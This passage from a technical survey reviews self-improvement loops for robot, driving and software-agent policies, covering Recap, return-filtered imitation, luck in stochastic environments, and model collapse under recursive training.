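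In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) train a robot to search for objects by copying an expert that already knows where they are. If the robot has looked in place A and found nothing, the object could still be in B or C, and in such cases the expert goes to B or C. The robot's own rollouts provide the histories of failed searches, and the expert provides the actions to copy. With training error $\varepsilon$, their bound on the gap to a standard exploration strategy grows with $\varepsilon K$ over $K$ episodes, whereas a learner with the same training error on fixed histories can have a gap of order $\varepsilon K^2$.

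Self-training loops usually have a score instead of such an expert. A score doesn't show which action would have been better, so the linear bound does not automatically apply. The loop needs some other reliable signal in the states it visits.

A simulator also has to be faithful. Wang, Yuan and colleagues prove a second bound that uses the simulator's error at each step instead of the policy's, and this bound also grows quadratically. Their example of a simulator is a language model that plays the user in practice conversations. If it accepts a bad edit that a real person would reject, the policy learns to make edits that satisfy the simulated user. Fine-tuning the simulator on human conversations improved the policies trained with it.

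### Recap: practice on real robots

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method from the company Physical Intelligence for improving robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the target task. RoboCat, a 2023 robot policy by Konstantinos Bousmalis and co-workers, had already improved by training on data from its own attempts.

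Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, points out that a robot trained simply to copy its earlier attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. Recap therefore has to work out which actions helped. Each round goes as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
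2. A value network learns from all the data so far to predict the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Each action gets a label, "positive" or "negative", according to whether the following 50 steps made enough progress.
4. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels. When it runs, it always receives the label "positive".

Suppose the value network predicts 400 more steps at one moment and 330 more steps 50 steps later. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is 20. If the second prediction were 370, the advantage would be −20. For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the advantage threshold so that about 40% of the new rollout data counted as positive. Human corrections always counted as positive.

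The value network learns from complete recorded outcomes, without bootstrapping or maximizing over untried actions. Each round therefore resembles the single improvement step that Brandfonbrener and colleagues favoured, repeated with fresh data. Failures stay in the data, so the value network can learn from them. The policy and value network restart from their pre-trained versions each round, which Amin and colleagues found helped avoid drift.

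| Task | Rounds | New attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 2 | 300 autonomous | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more items per hour after two |
| Boxes | 2 | 600 autonomous, 360 with corrections | Fewer boxes per hour after one round, twice the starting rate after two |
| Espresso | 1 | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | More than twice as many drinks per hour; about half as many failures |

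The T-shirt result gives the clearest evidence for new rollouts because it used no corrections after the initial demonstrations. The gain came from the robot's own attempts and the human success labels. The second round mainly made the robot faster, since most attempts already succeeded. For boxes and espresso, the experiments added rollouts and corrections together and don't separate their effects. Amin and colleagues think corrections mostly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it would not find on its own, while autonomous practice improves details such as speed.

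The box result also suggests that one round is too few to judge a loop. The rate fell after the first round and rose after the second, so anyone who stopped after one would have concluded that practice hurt. But with only two rounds, it is hard to know whether the drop came from the method or from variation between training runs.

How the policy learns from the rollouts also matters. Amin and colleagues trained on the T-shirt data with two other methods, PPO and advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which resembles filtered imitation because it gives most of the weight to actions with a high advantage. Both struggled to improve on the policy that had started the practice. These methods began from a version of the model without the advantage labels, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it shows that real rollouts alone do not guarantee a gain.

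In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded in 97% of attempts after two rounds. This would be strong evidence for autonomous practice if the training used no corrections, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. The main text states that there were none, while the appendix lists 658 correction episodes and about 1,000 autonomous ones for the same experiment.

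### A driving planner that stores its corrections

When a car's driving policy causes a crash, the useful moment to correct may be several seconds earlier. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a loop that uses nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded real traffic. Their planner chooses among 4,096 paths, each covering the next four seconds.

In each round, the planner drives through a set of scenarios. The method flags collisions, departures from the road, near misses, and moments when the planner waits or moves differently from the recorded human driver. It then scores alternative paths for the moments leading up to each event, using rules for safety, progress, comfort and similar criteria. If the car is still close to where the human driver was, similarity to the human's path also counts toward the score. The best alternatives become training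 targets, and a memory of up to 4,096 examples keeps corrections from earlier rounds in the training mixture.

On 272 difficult scenarios, the planner's score rose from 60.7 to 83.5 in five rounds. In the first round, the planner became safer but too cautious, with its collision score rising from 75.6 to 91.4 and its progress score falling from 94.8 to 74.7. By the fifth round, the progress score was back up to 91.8 and the collision score was 93.2.

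Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the method, which makes it possible to see where the gain came from:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving in the same scenarios | 60.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Own rollouts, with targets based on the human's path | 66.4 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| Own rollouts, with rule-scored corrections | 71.3 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
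| Full method, with the memory and some human driving | 71.6 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.5 |

Adding more human driving from the same scenarios barely helped. Adding states from the planner's own rollouts did help, but when the targets came from the human's path, most of that gain disappeared by the fifth round. This makes sense because the human's path may be wrong for a car that has drifted into another lane. Rule-scored corrections added 12.6 points by the fifth round, and the full method added another 7.3. Nearly all of those 7.3 points probably came from the memory, since a version without the added human driving still reached 82.6.

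So the rollouts reached the states where the planner needed more training, but most of the useful training signal came from the rules. These rules overlap with the benchmark's score, which also rewards safety, comfort and progress. The planner also trained on the scenarios used to test it, so its score of 83.5 does not estimate its performance on new roads. During training, the other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did. In a separate test on the same scenarios, where the other cars reacted to the planner, its score still rose from 65.3 to 78.4.

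### Improvement across robot generations

Many robot tasks consist of stages, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. If a robot passes each of four stages 60% of the time, it completes 13% of attempts. Raising the success rate of one stage to 90% increases this to 19%. More attempts then also reach the later stages, where they can reveal new problems. But the gain disappears if training on that stage lowers the success rates of the other three from 60% to 52%.

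Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Physical RSI*, designed their loop with this in mind ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). In each generation, the method finds the stage where attempts break down, selects relevant experience and improves the policy offline while keeping it near the previous one. It then mixes the old weights $\theta$ with the new weights $\theta'$,

$$\theta^{(i)} = (1-\alpha_i)\,\theta + \alpha_i\,\theta',$$

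for several values of $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. Only the mixture that performs best over the full set of tasks goes on to the next generation.

The final policy completed 20.7% of attempts on RoboDojo-Sim, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, compared with 14.9% for the next-best policy on the leaderboard. That is a large lead, but Yang and colleagues don't report scores for the starting policy or individual generations, or any experiments with parts of the method removed. The selected experience includes examples of successful behaviour as well as the robot's own attempts, and the starting policy can combine several earlier ones. The result shows that the complete system works well in simulation, but it doesn't show how much the repeated rollouts contributed.

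Selecting the final policy on the benchmark could also have inflated its score. The random seed seems to have had little effect, since the policy completed 21.1% of attempts with the seed used for selection, and 20.3% and 20.8% with two others. All three tests used the same tasks, so they don't show how the policy would perform on different ones.

### Software agents and borrowed demonstrations

Software agents can also execute their rollouts, by clicking through a real application and checking what happened. *ReST meets ReAct*, an early example, trained a question-answering agent on its own searches and reasoning over two rounds, using AI feedback to score them. It started from a large model and produced a small one that performed about as well with roughly a hundredth of the parameters, though much of the small model's ability presumably came from the large model whose trajectories it copied.

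He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EE-MCP*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model over up to three rounds. The model could use an application's buttons and menus or call its functions directly. In each round, the method looked for weaknesses, generated new tasks and collected demonstrations of them from Claude, a stronger model. It added these demonstrations and the model's own successful attempts to the training data, then retrained from the base model. Claude also judged whether attempts had succeeded. The method kept an "experience bank" of short written rules, which the model could read without retraining.

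| Tasks completed | Chrome (45 tasks) | VS Code (30 tasks) | LibreOffice Calc (45 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| Experience bank, no retraining | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Retraining and experience bank | 35 | 13 | 19 |

The gain of eight tasks in Chrome came in the first round, and neither of the next two rounds improved on it. The training data began with 44 demonstrations from Claude and grew to 79 examples over the loop. Claude demonstrated the same tasks later used for testing, so some of this gain could also come from memorising them. The results offer little support for repeated practice. Although He and colleagues describe a version that trains only on the agent's own successes, their main comparisons do not isolate its effect.

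After retraining, the model completed three fewer tasks in VS Code and one fewer in Calc, losses small enough that chance could easily explain them. He et al. suspect that Claude's way of working did not suit the smaller model. In Calc, retraining lowered the share of actions made through direct function calls from 61.5% to 47.8%.

The experience bank can use rollouts to improve an agent without changing the policy's weights. In one case, the base model called a printing function incorrectly and then clicked around for 17 steps without success. After a comparison of successful and failed attempts produced the rule "press Ctrl+P", the agent opened the print dialog in one step. Because the rule is stored in the bank, a bad one would be easier to remove than a habit learned in training. In Chrome, the bank alone raised completed tasks from 27 to 29 by the second round.

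### The cost of real execution

Real attempts take robot time that generated rollouts do not. If every T-shirt attempt in Recap used its full 200 seconds, one round of 300 attempts would take almost 17 robot-hours, or a little over four hours on each of the four robots. The box task allowed 600 seconds per attempt, so 960 attempts could take 160 robot-hours, or about 53 hours on each of three robots. These figures exclude the time people spend resetting the scene, labelling attempts and correcting the robot.

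Failed rollouts can also do physical damage. If a policy spoils one box in five, 600 attempts waste 120 boxes before the next version is ready. Crushed boxes are tolerable, but collisions on public roads aren't, which is one reason to run the driving planner's rollouts in a simulator. Expert supervision can prevent some damage on real robots, but it doesn't remove the risk. Amin and colleagues note that taking over is disruptive and that even experts don't correct mistakes consistently.

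Simulators make many more attempts practical. In *FluxVLA Engine*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), online practice raised a robot policy's average success from 66.2% to 76.2% on one set of simulated tasks and from 45.9% to 61.3% on another. Li and colleagues caution that a policy that succeeds in simulation may not work reliably on a real robot. For example, camera images may be slightly out of date when the robot acts on them, and a planned movement may exceed what its joints can do. The policy cannot learn to handle such problems through more practice in a simulator that leaves them out.

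An executed rollout can also be scored incorrectly. If a person or a success detector accepts a shirt with the collar facing down, Recap's value network learns to score the actions that led there as progress, and the next policy may get faster at folding shirts the wrong way. The strict collar test worked because people defined that outcome as a failure. In the software experiments, Claude supplied demonstrations and judged the results, so if it misunderstood how to complete a task, both the demonstrations and the judgments could be wrong.

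A loop that learns only from successes also works poorly when the first policy rarely or never succeeds. If the policy completes a task once in a thousand attempts on average, 300 attempts have only a 26% chance of producing at least one success. If it cannot complete the task, more attempts produce nothing to copy. He and colleagues' agent completed none of the 15 hard spreadsheet tasks, even with the demonstrations or the experience bank.

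Human corrections can get a robot past such a barrier, and scores for individual stages can reward progress before the whole task succeeds. The driving method searches for the last moments when a better choice was still possible. It discards states where it finds no acceptable path, because copying any path from there would train the planner to make another mistake.

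## Does filtering by return select skill or luck?

A robot that drops a shirt can still earn a high return if the shirt happens to land neatly folded. The return is measured correctly, but copying the drop would be a mistake. Running rollouts in the real environment therefore removes false scores but not luck. The harm from luck depends on how random the task is and how the training loop uses returns to build its training data.

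### Weighting rollouts by their return

One way to iterate on measured returns is to train the next policy to imitate all of the current policy's rollouts, good and bad, weighting each in proportion to its return. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed conditions under which a procedure of this kind always increases the mean return, even when it changes the policy's parameters a lot. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalised their approach for robot control.

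The proof is short. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$ if the current policy $\pi$ makes all later decisions, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q$ over the actions $\pi$ takes. With exact imitation, the new policy is

$$\pi'(a\mid s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

If the new policy makes one decision and the old policy makes the rest, the expected return is

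$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Q] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]} = V(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(Q)}{V(s)}.$$

Variance is never negative, so this is at least $V(s)$. The same holds in every state, so following the new policy throughout can't lower the return either. Luck averages out because the failed rollouts are included. An action that succeeds three times in ten gets weight from three rollouts and none from the other seven, so its total weight matches its average return.

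*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeated rounds lead to the best policy. The proof assumes positive rewards, fresh rollouts from the current policy in every round, and a policy that fits the weighted data exactly. A real network trained on a few hundred rollouts fits the weighted data only approximately, so an individual round can still make the policy worse.

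The guaranteed gain can also be small. In the earlier HalfCheetah example, the rollouts averaged 5,000 and the top tenth averaged 6,300, which implies a standard deviation of about 740 if returns are normal. If we treat each rollout as a single choice and assume the differences are all skill, weighting by return raises the average to only about 5,110. Subtracting 2,500 from every return first would double the gain, but copying the top tenth would still raise the average far more, which makes hard thresholds tempting.

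### A winning gamble passes the filter

Suppose a safe action always returns 1, and a gamble returns 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The gamble averages 0.6, so a policy that chooses each action half the time averages 0.8. A filter that keeps only returns above 1 leaves only winning gambles, so the retrained policy always gambles and averages 0.6.

Every return in this example is correct, and a million more rollouts would give the same result. Later rounds can't repair the damage either, because the policy no longer takes the safe action. Other ways of using the same rollouts give very different results:

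| Training rule | Safe choices after one round | Return after one round | Return after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by return | 62.5% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Keep returns above 0.5 | 76.9% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Keep returns above 1 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weight by the exponential of the return | 48.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The last rule fails because the exponential gives too much weight to large returns. The average of $e^R$, where $R$ is the return, is 2.92 for the gamble and 2.72 for the safe action. Štrupl and colleagues show that increasing transformations of the reward can change which policy is best, contrary to an earlier claim, so their proof allows only linear transformations. Taking the exponential of each action's *expected* return would still favor the safe action here, since $e^1$ is larger than $e^{0.6}$.

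The threshold of 0.5 does better than weighting by return, so thresholds are not always harmful. Russo (2026) explains the difference in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. When the outcome is either success or failure, keeping only the successes is the same as weighting by return, so imitating them exactly can't lower the success rate, even in a random environment. This applies to programs that pass or fail their tests and to robot attempts that people label as successes or failures.

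A threshold turns a graded return into success or failure, and the policy gets better at passing the threshold. In the example, the chance of a return above 1 rises from 15% to 30%. For a single decision, the effect on the average return is

$$\frac{\text{gain from the threshold}}{\text{gain from weighting by return}} = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_{\text{pass}}}{\mathrm{CV}_{\text{return}}}\times\mathrm{Corr}.$$

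CV is the standard deviation across the policy's actions divided by the mean. Russo computes it for both the actions' chances of passing and their expected returns, and Corr is the correlation between the two. The expected returns of 1 and 0.6 have a CV of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the chances of passing are 1 and 0.3. Their CV is 0.54 and the correlation is 1, so the gain grows from 0.05 to 0.11. With a threshold of 1, the chances are 0 and 0.3. Their CV rises to 1, but the correlation is −1, so the gain becomes a loss of 0.2.

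Russo also describes a choice among 100 slot-machine arms. One pays close to 0.9 every time, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay nearly 0 or nearly 1. If these 99 all follow the arcsine distribution, which is typical of the shapes in the example, weighting by return raises the good arm's share of choices from 1% to 1.8%, and keeping only returns above 0.8 raises it to 3%. Keeping only returns above 0.99 cuts it to 0.24%, because the volatile arms pass that threshold more often. A filter can therefore beat weighting by return, the guaranteed method, at one threshold and make the policy worse at a slightly higher one.

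Keeping only successes may also change the policy very little. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the policy takes them equally often, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible improvement.

In longer tasks, successful rollouts also pass through states the robot reached by luck. The next policy can copy the actions without reliably reaching those states, so its training data may contain few examples of the states it usually reaches. Russo proves that this mismatch disappears when the environment adds no randomness, as in text generation, the setting assumed in ReST.

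### When several goals share the data

Some loops reuse failures by changing the goal. If a robot aims for the left shelf and ends up at the right one, the loop stores the attempt as an example of reaching the right shelf. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that training on such data amounts to two steps. The first averages the policies for all the goals, and the second gives more weight to actions that tend to reach the requested goal:

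$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_g p(g\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,g),\qquad \pi'(a\mid s,g)\propto \bar\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a,g).$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $p(g\mid s)$ is how often the robot pursues it in state $s$, and $Q(s,a,g)$ measures how likely the averaged policy is to reach it after action $a$. The second step always improves on the averaged policy, but the averaged policy may be much worse than the original one. In an example with two tasks, the two steps together lowered the reward by 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that in some problems every round lowers the chance of success.

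The smallest example comes from Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. There are two goals and two actions, and each action reaches its own goal with probability $\alpha$ and the other goal otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the best policy always picks the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. If both goals are equally common, its data contain both actions equally often, and 60% of the rollouts that end on the left used the left action. The retrained policy therefore picks the left action only 60% of the time when the goal is on the left, and its success rate falls to

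$$0.6\times0.6 + 0.4\times0.4 = 52\%.$$

Further rounds do not change this. The robot has learned from its lucky misses, and more data would not undo that. In general the loss is $(1-\alpha)(2\alpha-1)$, which is zero when $\alpha = 1$. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) later proved that methods of this kind come close to the best policy when the environment is close enough to deterministic.

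A loop with a single goal avoids this problem because every rollout pursues the same outcome. There is only one policy to average, so only the improvement step remains. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the method is then the same as reward-weighted regression. Averaging is also harmless when different goals lead to different states. This is mostly true of a language model that works on many problems, because the problem is part of the state.

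Keeping old rollouts can reintroduce averaging even with a single goal. In the gambling example, five rounds of weighting by return produce a policy that earns 0.97. If the sixth round trains on equal numbers of rollouts from this policy and the original one, the next policy earns only 0.92. The guarantee still holds, but it applies to improvement over the mixture, not over the latest policy.

With several goals, one can undo the averaging by also training a policy that ignores the goal and dividing by its action probabilities. This correction improved the median result by only 3% on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, but the improvement was 149% when the data contained mostly poor actions and 62% when the goals were skewed. Standard benchmarks can therefore hide the averaging problem.

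### Asking a policy for a high return

Return-conditioned methods, such as the Decision Transformer, train on all the rollouts. The policy learns to predict each action from the state and the return that followed, and these methods give it a high target return when it runs. This is close to filtering, because the policy imitates the actions in rollouts that achieved the target return.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the gap between the requested and the achieved return by

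$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, $\alpha$ is the share of rollouts that reach the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. When rewards are between 0 and 1, $H = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1.2 if one rollout in ten reaches the requested return. If only one in a thousand does, the bound is about 100, ten times the largest possible return. The rarer the requested return, the more likely it is that luck produced it. Random starting states don't affect the bound, because the policy sees where it starts.

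Selecting for lucky outcomes can make a policy much worse. In one example, a safe action pays 0.99, and a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A policy that chooses equally between them earns 0.5 on average, but requesting a return of 1 produces a policy that always gambles and earns 0.01 on average.

In another example, the old policy takes a good action 1% of the time and a bad action the other 99%. The good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad one 1%. Both actions therefore produce the same number of successes, so the new policy takes each half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this example to show that no choice of requested return makes the method optimal. In a loop with fresh rollouts, however, the success rate would rise from 2% to 50% in the first round and to 98% in the second.

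Return filtering can also mislead in a deterministic environment, because an action's return depends on what the old policy did next. Suppose one first action leads to a path with a reward of 1 per correct step, but the old policy takes the correct step only 10% of the time. Another leads to a path with a reward of 0.5 per correct step, where the old policy is correct half the time. Among rollouts with a return of 5, those on the second path, which is worse, outnumber those on the first by about 98 to 1. Value bootstrapping can avoid this by combining steps from different rollouts.

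D4RL's simulated robots behave almost deterministically, so results on them reveal little about luck in the environment. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) therefore built three tasks that involve chance: a gambling problem, Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes refuses to use one column, and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. On 2048, the return-conditioned policy won about 60% of the time whether it trained on 5% or all of the 5 million recorded steps, so a lack of data can't explain its mistakes.

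### Averaging out the luck

The simplest remedy is to make the filter random. Russo rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each rollout a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling example, this keeps every winning gamble and half of the safe choices. Of 100 rollouts, 25 safe choices and 15 gambles survive on average, so safe choices make up 62.5% of the surviving data, the same share as with weighting by return. The guarantee then applies, but progress is still slow.

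Repeating the same actions and averaging their returns estimates their value more directly. A single gamble beats the safe action 30% of the time, but the average of ten gambles beats it only 4.7% of the time. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of averaging to ReST for language models that answer questions together. Each model can search, answer confidently or mark its answer as a guess, and the reward is accuracy minus a small penalty for each search. For every question, the method groups 32 rollouts by their sequence of actions, chooses the sequence with the highest average reward, and trains on the best rollout with that sequence.

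Suppose guessing is right 10% of the time and searching is right 70% of the time, with a small penalty for searching. A correct guess then has the highest return, and 16 guesses include at least one correct answer 81% of the time. Training on only the best rollout would therefore usually teach the model to guess, even though searching has the higher average return.

After three rounds, the models searched on 18% to 48% of the questions in the two training benchmarks, down from at least 97%. Accuracy rose sharply when a model's search tool didn't suit the questions and fell slightly when it did. This shows that the full method works, but Eisenstein and colleagues don't compare it with ordinary ReST, so we don't know how much the averaging contributed.

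Long robot rollouts rarely repeat exactly, so a learned value has to average over their outcomes. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) proposes conditioning on an action's advantage, which measures how much better it is than the policy's average choice. In the gambling example, the true advantages are 0.2 for the safe action and −0.2 for the gamble. But subtracting the average return from a winning gamble's own return gives it an apparent advantage of 1.2. To remove the luck, the estimate has to average over many outcomes of the same action. Recap does this only partly, because luck within its 50 measured steps can still earn an action a "positive" label. Using a learned value also brings back extrapolation error.

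A third approach is to condition only on what the policy controls. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained by imitation can reliably reach a requested outcome only if that outcome is independent of the environment's randomness. Their method, ESPER, sorts rollouts into groups that reflect the policy's behaviour but don't help predict the environment's next state. It then replaces each rollout's return with its group's average. The scores below are the best average returns, where 1 is perfect play:

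| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four baseline is uncertain because the same paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2. The gains on the other two tasks are clear, although CQL also solves the gambling problem. ESPER needs a good dynamics model, and its training method is sensitive to settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the groups can still contain information about chance events, which would only move the problem from the returns to the groups.

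### How to tell whether a filter selects luck

Scoring the surviving rollouts again reveals scorer noise but not luck in the environment, since a winning gamble still has a return of 2. Detecting that luck requires running the same actions again from the same states. In the gambling example, the survivors' average would then fall from 2 to 0.6. This test is easy in a simulator that can restore a saved state, but hard with a real shirt.

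Another test needs only existing data. Across all the rollouts, the gamble wins 30% of the time, but among those that pass the filter, it wins every time. For longer tasks, one can train two models to predict the next state from the current state and action, and give one of them the filter result as an extra input. If that input improves predictions on held-out data, chance events probably helped rollouts pass, though a state description that omits relevant information could also explain the improvement. Paster and colleagues ran a version of this test on the gambling task, and policies performed worse when the outcome labels helped predict the next state.

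Such a test detects luck but doesn't measure whether the filter makes the policy worse. With a threshold of 0.5, every surviving gamble is also a win, yet the policy improves. Checking for harm requires comparing the average returns of the old and new policies on fresh, unfiltered rollouts. In the gambling example, with about 130 rollouts from each policy, the fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would equal two standard errors.

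The size of the policy change gives a further check. For a single decision, Russo proves that the relative gain in the chance of passing the filter equals the χ² divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}-1\right)^2.$$

With a threshold of 1, this divergence is 1, so the chance of passing doubles. If passing reflected skill in proportion to return, the average return would also double, to 1.6. The measured return is only 0.6, so passing doesn't reflect skill in that proportion. In longer tasks the equality holds only approximately for the overall gain, and Russo leaves open how well the measure works in large-scale training.

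## What happens to the data over many rounds?

A filter that keeps rollouts that succeeded by luck can cause harm in a single round. Other problems appear only over many rounds, because each policy learns from data that earlier policies produced. The data can drift away from the original recordings and become less varied. Researchers disagree about whether this is inherent in the process or results from avoidable design choices, such as discarding the original data.

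### Repeatedly fitting a bell curve

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes *model collapse*, which can happen when generative models train on the output of earlier ones. At first the models lose rare cases. Later their output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

The simplest example is a normal distribution. Take $n$ numbers, estimate their mean and variance, draw $n$ new numbers from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write round $k$ in a form equivalent to

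$$\mu_{k+1} = \mu_k + \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt n}\,Z, \qquad \sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2\,\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}.$$

$Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $\chi^2_{n-1}$ is a random variable with mean $n-1$. Each round therefore multiplies the variance by a factor that averages 1, so no single round biases the variance. The spread still vanishes eventually because the factors compound. For example, a factor of 1.1 followed by one of 0.9 gives 0.99. The logarithm of the variance falls by about $1/(n-1)$ per round on average, so the typical variance after $k$ rounds is about $e^{-k/(n-1)}$ of the original. With 100 samples per round, the typical variance is about 95% of the original after five rounds, 36% after 100 and 0.6% after 500.

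A few rounds with plenty of samples therefore do little harm to the overall spread, but rare behaviour is more easily lost. If a behaviour appears $\lambda$ times in the original data, Suresh and colleagues show that the chance of losing it within $k$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda/k}$. For five rounds, this bound is 14% with 10 appearances and 0.005% with 50. A behaviour that appears only once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

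The mean also wanders. Its expected squared distance from the starting point is $k\sigma^2/n$ after $k$ rounds, which grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the proof by Shumailov and colleagues, the expected distance from the original distribution diverges because the mean wanders, not because variety is lost. This difference matters for a policy because a robot can work well with no variety if it always applies the right torque, but it may fall over if its average torque has wandered.

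Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and whether a result counts as collapse can depend on which definition is used. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while another group cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

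Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, training each generation on text produced by the previous one. Without any original text in their training data, later generations became worse at predicting real text. The decline was minor when every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to everything collected so far. They worked out the error exactly for linear regression with $d$ inputs, $T$ data points per batch and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For the $n$th model it is

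$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

When data accumulate, batch $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise has a weight of $1/i$ and contributes $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these contributions never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. By the tenth model, the squared error is 1.55 times that of the first model if data accumulate and 10 times if they are replaced. Growing the training set at the same rate isn't enough to bound the error if the set contains only the latest model's output. In that case, the squared error of the $n$th model grows with the logarithm of $n$ and reaches 2.93 times the first model's by the tenth.

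Their experiments mostly agreed with this. Small language models trained from scratch on children's stories got worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, and stayed level or improved when the stories accumulated. For images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

The bound assumes that the noise in every batch averages to zero. Suppose instead that each generated batch shifts the answers by $b$ in the same direction, as could happen if the scorer overrates lunges. With the same weights, the tenth model is off by $b(1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/10) = 1.93b$ if the data accumulate and by $9b$ if they are replaced. A systematic error grows much more slowly when the data accumulate, but it still grows without limit.

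Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not filter the generated data, and a good filter can reverse the result. Costello and colleagues replaced their data in every round, yet accuracy rose because they kept only correct solutions. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unverified arithmetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the generator had trained on one-fiftieth as much data. A verifier with a quality of about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect, was enough for the new model to outperform its generator.

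### What filtering does to variety

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which someone picks one of $K$ generated samples, with a preference for high rewards $r$, and the next model learns from the picks. If $K$ is large and each model fits its data exactly, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

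$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

This is also the distribution that maximises expected reward minus a penalty of strength $1/t$ on the KL divergence from the first model. Each round therefore weakens the penalty, even if nobody changes a setting. If two outputs start out equally common and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the better one is 2.7 times as common after ten rounds and about 150 times as common after 50.

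The expected reward provably rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the rewards vary. In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain. In the exact theory, the balance between equally rewarded outputs stays the same, but with finite samples it shifts by chance. If 50 rollouts survive each round and two methods of folding a shirt are equally good, the chance that two random rollouts use different methods falls by 2% per round on average. After five rounds it is 90% of its original value, and after 50 rounds it is 36%.

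Mixing in original data limits the change. Let generated data make up a share $s$ of the training data, and let the filter keep one rollout in $K$. Filtering can make a trajectory at most $K$ times as likely. If $c_t$ is the largest factor by which any trajectory has become more common than in the original data, then

$$c_{t+1} \le (1-s) + sK\,c_t.$$

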